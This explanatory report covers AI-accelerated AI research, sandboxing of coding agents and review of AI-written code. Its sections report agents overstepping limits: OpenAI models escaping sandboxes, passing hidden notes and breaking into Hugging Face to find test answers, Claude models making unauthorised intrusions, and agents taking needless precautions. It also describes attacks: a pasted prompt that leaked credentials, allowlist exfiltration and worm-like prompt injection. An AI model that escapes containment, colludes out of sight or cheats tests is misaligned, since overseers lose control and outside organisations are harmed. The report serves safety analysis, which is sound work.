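Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the new bottleneck.

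Anthropic's staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas for projects and tools than the company can pursue.

The formula underestimates the speedup in one respect, because it assumes that the mixture of work stays the same. When code takes less effort to produce, researchers may use more of it, for example by running ten quick tests instead of thinking hard about which one to run. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used a standard economic model that allows for this. Anthropic had reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and got no help with anything else, the model implies that each now produces about 2.8 times as much research (the square root of 8).

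Kwa also points out that the 8-fold increase doesn't fit a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. In that case, researchers who stopped coding entirely could use only twice as much code. But some of the new code may not be worth much. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. Kwa allows for this and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 times, though colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

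Computing power also limits research, because researchers who come up with more ideas don't automatically get more chips to test them on. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that labour accounts for slightly more than half of research progress and computing power for the rest. By that rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research overall about 1.8 times as fast.

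### When the automated share grows

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that the automated share of the work doesn't stay at 50%. Agents that began by writing code now also run it, look into crashes and suggest what to try next. If automated work is done 10 times faster, raising its share from 50% to 90% increases the overall speed-up from 1.8 times to 5.3 times.

Whether f can come close to 100% depends largely on research judgement. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April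 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, which made it easier for the models to do better. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but these models were still far from replacing the researchers.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring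 rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic adds that most AI progress doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Inventions such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and agents are good at this. If that is right, a company could automate most of its progress before its models had good research taste, although, by the formula, the work that still needed a person's judgement would limit its speed.

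A more dramatic possibility is that AI progress feeds on itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces better models. Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, and Epoch AI both study models of this loop. The main question is whether progress could keep accelerating even if an AI company got no more computing power.

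How much automated programming speeds up AI development depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make. In a simple example, AI does all the research, doubling the quality of the AI doubles the research effort, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and just under 7 months, so progress speeds up. If each needs 3 times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though the research is fully automated. Scarce computing power makes the second case more likely, because extra labour then adds less to the total effort.

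### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most figures about its own use of AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, up from a few per cent before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Code per engineer has risen 8-fold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) agrees that the amount of code is a poor measure of productivity in research.

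Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how Anthropic worded the question and how long people spent answering it. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, which Kwa describes, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers were using much weaker tools, so AI probably does help Anthropic's staff a great deal, but we can't tell from the survey whether they produce 4 times as much or only twice as much.

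In September, Anthropic reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This figure is more relevant than measures of coding alone because it also covers research. Anthropic rated its own work, and deciding whether a person or a model led a project takes some judgement. The trend may be more useful than the level if Anthropic rates its projects consistently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

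OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. An intern usually does research that someone else has chosen, so the name suggests a system between a coder and a researcher. OpenAI also raised serious unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build more powerful successors.

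### Is AI progress already faster?

Figures about code and staff time are indirect evidence that AI research has sped up. If it has, models should also be improving faster. To check this, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where it had access to internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

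METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). In April, Anthropic had said that AI's contribution was well short of a doubling.

The result depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence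 that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if METR is right about the doubling, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Growth in computing power didn't speed up, so methods must have improved 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour speedup is now about 10 times.

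That is very different from Kwa's July figure of 2.5, which covers only the help researchers get with coding. The newer models may be much better, or they may now help with a lot besides code. AI may also account for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests another reason why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit that OpenAI got in 2024 from reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast when the company introduced them, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic's later speedup was similar in size. Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, on three of the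 four measures it examined.

This is a good objection, and METR partly accepts it, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. The disagreement is about why Anthropic has kept up that pace since then. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, along with other material.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

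We can't tell from a sudden drop in loss alone whether people or AI did the research behind it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that people could have done it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. A company that fixed such problems and could finally use its computing power well would see a similar drop without much help from AI.

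Loss is also a rather narrow measure. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, so the trend may overstate progress at a company that has been concentrating on code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve with the article.

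### What forecasters make of it

In response to METR's report, the AI Futures Project calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the report, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

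Several of the group's methods point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they aren't independent. Some start from METR's estimate and others from what Anthropic reports about itself, so a mistake in either would affect more than one method. The group's record is mixed but respectable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

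Davidson also now expects full automation sooner, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without faster growth in computing power. They don't rule out the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace, and Davidson is undecided on whether it will. Even with such a cap, developers would have much less time to test each model before the next one.

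### The first important deployment is inside the company

These forecasts weaken the safety case for a narrow goal, even if the coding model itself is narrow. If a company uses a coding model to discover a better way of training models, it can use that method to train a general model. Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. So testing a coding model's knowledge of viruses can't show whether the company's plan is safe, because the next model may have much more of that knowledge.

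The company also uses each model before anyone else does. Unlike a chatbot, which has most of its effects after release, an AI research agent can have its most important effects while it is still secret. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it includes internal models. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than their customers can.

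At an AI company, an agent may work on the programs that train and test its successor. A mistake there can do more damage than a bug in a customer's website. For example, an agent might write a flawed scoring program that rewards the next model for cheating, and that model might then write the scoring programs for its own successor. Anthropic worries that rare bad behaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors. An agent could also use its access to these programs for sabotage, and human reviewers already struggle to keep up with the code.

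Outsiders might also try to steal the results. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Keeping a model off the market would not prevent such theft.

Safety tests that wait until public release therefore come too late. A developer needs to test a model before its own researchers start relying on it, and to keep testing as they give it more work. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. The public could not judge at the time whether they had.

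OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as one of the measures for setting common limits. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A company can measure loss early, before a model has learned to work as an agent. However, as Kaplan describes, two models with the same loss may differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning.

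Automated research could also help with safety, as Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models suggests. But the bottleneck formula applies to safety work too. If agents can do 90% of the work of building a model but only 50% of the work of checking it, and they do their share 10 times faster, building speeds up 5.3 times and checking only 1.8 times. A company would then have to slow down building, assign many more people to checking, or check each model less thoroughly.

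## How far can a sandbox contain a coding agent?

If agents write code faster than people can check it, a developer can still limit what the agents can do by keeping them in a sandbox. A chatbot hardly needs one, because it only produces text and a person decides what to do with it, but a coding agent has to run commands to do its job.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) argues that programmers gain most from an agent when it can work without interruption and even install missing software. But on a personal laptop, the agent can also reach passwords and keys unrelated to the project.

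Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which engineers call the blast radius. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year before the article.

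Overall risk can rise even as failures become rarer. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and each failure costs $1,000, an average of $1 per task. If a better model fails once in 10,000 tasks but has enough access that each failure costs $1 million, the average rises to $100. A sandbox limits the damage whether the cause is a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. But Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

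### The layers of a sandbox

A program has to ask the core of the operating system, called the kernel, before it can open a file or a network connection. The lightest sandboxes make the kernel refuse some of these requests. On Apple computers, OpenAI's Codex uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS. On Linux, it combines seccomp, which limits the kinds of request a program can make, with Landlock, which limits the files it can reach. By default, Codex's sandbox blocks the network and lets the agent edit files only in the current project's folder. Claude Code's sandbox has similar defaults, using Seatbelt on Apple computers and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. It lets the agent read files outside that folder, so it relies on the blocked network to keep any secrets the agent reads on the machine.

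A container gives an agent its own file system and its own list of running programs, so that it can't see the rest of the computer. Codex's cloud version works in a container on OpenAI's machines. But ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so an agent may be able to escape through a flaw in the kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in its chat service. gVisor handles many of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the real kernel. The files last only for the session. This setup protects the user's computer very well, but the agent can't work on anything stored there.

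A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders its user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. However, companies found that the virtual machine also stopped the security software on their employees' computers from monitoring Cowork. Although administrators can collect logs afterwards, Anthropic acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring.

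All of these can be combined with a network allowlist, which names the addresses an agent may contact. Credentials need separate treatment, because an agent with a password can do damage far outside its sandbox. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent needs a key to contact the company that runs its model, and a hijacked agent could leak that key. They conclude that the key must stay outside the container. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a single-session token, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

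Microsoft faced a similar choice with Azure SRE Agent, an agent for its cloud service. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) explains that human review made agents safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials kept them autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft compromised by putting the controls in the software around the model, so they don't depend on the model behaving well.

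Vyskočil and colleagues consider lists of forbidden commands insecure, because agents find other ways to do the same thing, sometimes just to finish the job the user gave them. The remaining safeguard is to ask a person for approval before each risky action.

### How carefully do people approve requests?

At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each, and the problem appeared within weeks. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive user would approve most of it too. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to eventually give in and choose "allow all".

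Adding the operating-system sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that stayed within safe limits. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They supervise the job as a whole, so they have to notice when it starts to go wrong. This is harder when commands are more complicated or one person is running several agents.

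Anthropic has since automated much of the approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, another model checks each command. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that overstep, which Anthropic calls "overeager". If an agent attempts four such actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. With ten attempts, it is about 84%. Anthropic therefore treats auto mode as an extra layer within a sandbox.

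Approval is of little use when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran an exercise in which an employee received an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. One of the prompt's setup steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 trials. The instruction seemed to come from the person the agent was working for, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

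### What it takes to install one package

A coding agent asked to add charts to a sales page may need to download a charting library. OpenAI originally gave the cloud version of Codex no network access while it worked. Users wanted to decide for themselves, and OpenAI agreed, partly because agents often need dependencies that the user forgot to install. Users can now allow network access for each project, either to chosen sites or to the whole internet.

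Each extra permission makes the agent more useful and increases the damage it could do:

| Permission | What the agent can do with it | What damage it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder only, no network | Write the chart code, but not run it without the library | Loss or corruption of the project's files |
| A package service inside the company | Install the packages stored there | Harm from a bad package, attacks on the service, messages to other agents that use it |
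| A public package site | Install almost any package | A much wider choice of bad packages, and leaks if the site accepts uploads |
| The whole internet | Read manuals and look up errors | Prompt injection from any page, leaks to any address |
| A password for private packages | Use the company's own libraries | Theft of private code, and tampering if the password allows uploads |
| Running outside the sandbox | Install software for the whole computer | Nearly anything the user could do |

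A cautious user could open the connection to one package site, let the agent install the library, and close the connection before the agent continues. This takes more effort than leaving the network open, and the user may have to repeat the steps if the library needs something else.

An allowlist can also permit more than its author intended. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in a user's folder could get Claude Cowork to send other files to an attacker's account. The files went to Anthropic's own service, which was on the allowlist because Cowork needs it to work. Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to do anything possible at that address, where before it saw the list as a set of safe destinations. It fixed this case by allowing only requests that carry the session's own token. For the same reason, OpenAI advises Codex users to restrict the kinds of request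 an agent can make as well as the sites it can visit.

Three other reports to Anthropic concerned the period before the sandbox was ready. Claude Code processed files from a new project before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run its own code before the user was asked. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing the files.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

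In July 2026, AI agents got out of OpenAI's sandboxes through an internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could attack software. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol caused most of the trouble. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install packages from the service, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch them.

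The first signs had appeared in training in May, when agents that should have worked separately began leaving notes for one another on the package service. On 26 May, one of them used the service to reach the internet. By July they were sharing discoveries and dividing up work. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by combining previously unknown software flaws with login details that other people had left exposed online. They ran their own code on dozens of servers there and obtained some private data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

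The agents were looking for test answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but after reading about the test online, they believed its scoring program would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

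OpenAI had several chances to intervene. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down the package service. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, without understanding that agents had been using the service to communicate. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to obtain credentials and communicate.

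OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test. That is reassuring about released products, but to measure a model's full capabilities, a developer has to remove some of those safeguards and then depends much more on the sandbox.

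### Open doors in other tests

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in these incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026), or about one in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation.

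In these cases, the models did not have to break out, because the testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no connection. In the most serious case, according to Fortune (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of data from a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In a similar accident in Irregular's environment, an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, according to OpenAI (2026).

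Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, while they attacked a simulated network. It told them which systems they could attack, but not what they could and couldn't do on the internet. The institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these was an attempt to use login details that another company's agent had left in public view. The test began on 25 July. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

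A stronger virtual machine would not have prevented the accidents at Irregular or the institute. Irregular needed to check that the connection was closed, which a simple automatic test could do before each run. The institute needed clearer limits on what models could do online and a way to enforce them.

### OpenAI stops training, twice

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes new rules for its research systems. A single compromised service should no longer be enough to give a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who receive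 a top-priority alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A month later, on 20 September, an internal research model also got out through a gap it found in OpenAI's network filtering, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

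OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company also used its strongest models to attack the new defences. These agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The results suggest that a sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next.

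OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release. 日本時事新聞's news report on the rules, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of ordering it to stop. An agent can run many commands in 35 seconds, but the harmful delay in July was the weeks between the first warnings and an effective response. An automatic stop would greatly shorten that delay, provided the monitor detects the problem.

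Most customers couldn't follow the offline rule. A developer can put copies of packages and manuals inside a training environment, but an agent that maintains a live website has to connect to it. Released models have at least finished safety training, which research models may not have, and they normally run with more safeguards.

### Is sandboxing enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mostly tries to judge other people's arguments. The dispute over why sandboxes failed in 2026 affects where developers put their effort. If companies ran the sandboxes badly, better engineering might solve much of the problem. If the models have become too good at attacking software, developers also need to make models less inclined to escape.

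There is good evidence that the engineering was poor. Green criticises OpenAI for doing nothing when a team first saw the message board, and for rebuilding the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's experience with its products also favours the optimists. Hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor, which security experts have tested for years, proved dependable, and the failures were in parts Anthropic had written itself.

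Other evidence suggests that even well-tested tools may not contain an agent. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security firm Trail of Bits, in which GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a virtual machine often enough to remove the tester's doubts. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has "too much attack surface", meaning too many features where an attacker might find a flaw. Anthropic's customers mostly wanted ordinary work done, so its products may have faced few determined attempts to escape. The Trail of Bits test, like OpenAI's tests on its own defences, is the better guide to what happens when a capable model tries to escape. Vyskočil and colleagues explicitly exclude such escapes from their security design, which assumes that the kernel and the isolation around the container can be trusted.

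Combining layers helps, but how much depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a sandbox has three layers and an agent gets through each in 1 attempt out of 100. If the failures are independent, it gets through all three in one attempt out of a million. Over 141,000 attempts, about as many runs as Anthropic reviewed, the chance of at least one escape is still about 13%. If a single flaw opens two of the layers, the rate rises to one in 10,000, and we should expect about 14 escapes. Agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI's did, increase the risk further, because after one succeeds, the others can use what it learned.

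Green also describes a danger that would remain even if no agent escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but they left instructions for one another in shared package storage, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that people's personal agents could influence one another in the same way through email, Slack and shared documents. Each hijacked agent would pass on instructions that hijack another, much as a computer worm copies itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions of this kind, but Green notes that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a laboratory.

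For coding agents, the shared channel could be a code repository or a list of reported bugs. Removing it would stop the spread, but agents that work on the same program have to share something. A developer could screen what passes between them and watch for unusual behaviour. That would make the sandbox safer, but its safety would then depend partly on monitors that can miss things.

The evidence supports using sandboxes alongside other protections. Most coding agents spend their time on ordinary programming, and a sandbox with no network and no stored passwords would prevent many of their accidents with little effort. A model as good at attacking software as GPT-5.6-Cyber, running with its safeguards off, needs much stricter containment, with no unnecessary shared services, monitoring from the start, and people or programs with the authority to stop it.

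### Harmful code can leave as finished work

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it is allowed to do there. In its example, an agent had access to a gym's reservation system, and nobody had limited whose reservations it could act on. Sandboxes mainly control what an agent can reach, but a coding agent must be able to reach the program it is working on. Narrower permissions don't fully solve this problem either, because the agent also needs permission to change that program.

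Even a sandbox that never fails can let a coding agent do harm through the files it is allowed to edit. Suppose an agent has no network access and no passwords, and can change only the files in one project. Its user asks for a faster login page, and the agent writes one that also accepts a second, secret password. No rule blocks the edit, because editing those files is the agent's job. The page passes its tests because nobody thought to test for a password that shouldn't exist.

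Somebody then merges the pull request, and the company's servers run the new page with access to every customer's account. An accidental security hole would reach the servers the same way. Running the page in a sandbox couldn't block that access, because a login page needs it to work. Someone or something has to examine the code to catch the second password before customers are at risk.

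## Can AI review the code that AI writes?

Before developers add a change to a program, someone other than its author usually reads it. The most obvious purpose of this code review is to catch mistakes that the automatic tests missed. Reviewers also learn how the program works, so they can repair it when the author is away. Approving a change also makes a named person responsible for the decision to accept it.

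When people wrote the code, reviewers could more or less keep up, because a change usually took longer to write than to read. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a person still needs as long as before to read it. Cat Wu, who runs the Claude Code product, says a plausible-looking pull request now takes "one engineer, one prompt" (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #95*).

Some open-source projects have had to decide what code review is for. The programming language Zig bans contributions written with AI, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026), and the ban suits its mission of mentoring contributors. Linux accepts them, but a person must review the code, sign for it and disclose the use of AI.

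### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

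He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, so AI or something else could have caused it.

The company as a whole ended up with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It closed the gap mostly by giving reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
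|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human review became less common and less thorough. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others, so code with no sign of AI was getting less attention too.

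*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had no ownership of the code got such pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

It is less clear whether AI-written code takes more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, but the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

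### What a revert rate can't detect

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as output doubled. They interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but it is much weaker evidence that quality held up.

People revert a change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change. A change therefore counts as a success even if it contains a security hole that nobody has found, a bug that the team repairs with a new change, or code that works today but will be very hard to modify next year. When He and colleagues looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, they found no excess, but they could link fixes to earlier changes only roughly because they had no data on which files each fix touched.

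The share of bad changes can also fall while their number rises, and it is the number that affects customers. At this company, reverts per developer rose by about 40% while pull requests rose by about 80%, so the share reverted fell by about 22%.

Developers also revert code for reasons other than defects. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that identifies overengineering as a leading reason why they revert agents' code. In its own tests of eight models, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11% to 59% of runs, depending on the set-up, even when the available evidence ruled out the danger. The extra code may work correctly, but someone still has to read it.

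### The checks a change can go through

A team can use more than one kind of check. In the previous section's example, a login page accepts a second password. Suppose this time that the agent added that password to make its own testing easier and accidentally left it in.

Tests come first because they take little effort to run, but this page passes them, as it did before. If the agent also wrote the tests, any misunderstanding of the request may be in both the code and the tests.

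Static analysis checks code for known patterns of error without running it. It would probably flag a password typed directly into the code, but might miss one that the page loads from a settings file. It applies its rules the same way every time and doesn't take the page's purpose into account.

An AI reviewer can compare the code with the request and flag a second password that nobody asked for. It needs instructions on which findings deserve a person's attention. A sample in Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* calls for separate passes for bugs, security, and agreement with the specification and plan. It reserves the label "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, and allows at most five minor complaints per review. Without a cap, a serious finding can get lost among remarks about naming.

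A team can then ask a model from another company to review the same change, in the hope that it makes different mistakes.

Human review is the expensive step, so teams increasingly reserve it for selected changes. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a program, and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest applies. The tool reads the policy from the main version of the code, so a pull request can't loosen the rules for its own approval. The internet company Cloudflare chooses its AI reviewer's model by the size of the change. Huxiu reports that the AI screens for obvious bugs and security risks, while people can override it and still make the difficult decisions about architecture.

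The last and strictest check is formal proof, in which a computer verifies a mathematical argument that the program meets its specification. Few teams use it for ordinary software.

### How the Claude Code team reviews Claude's work

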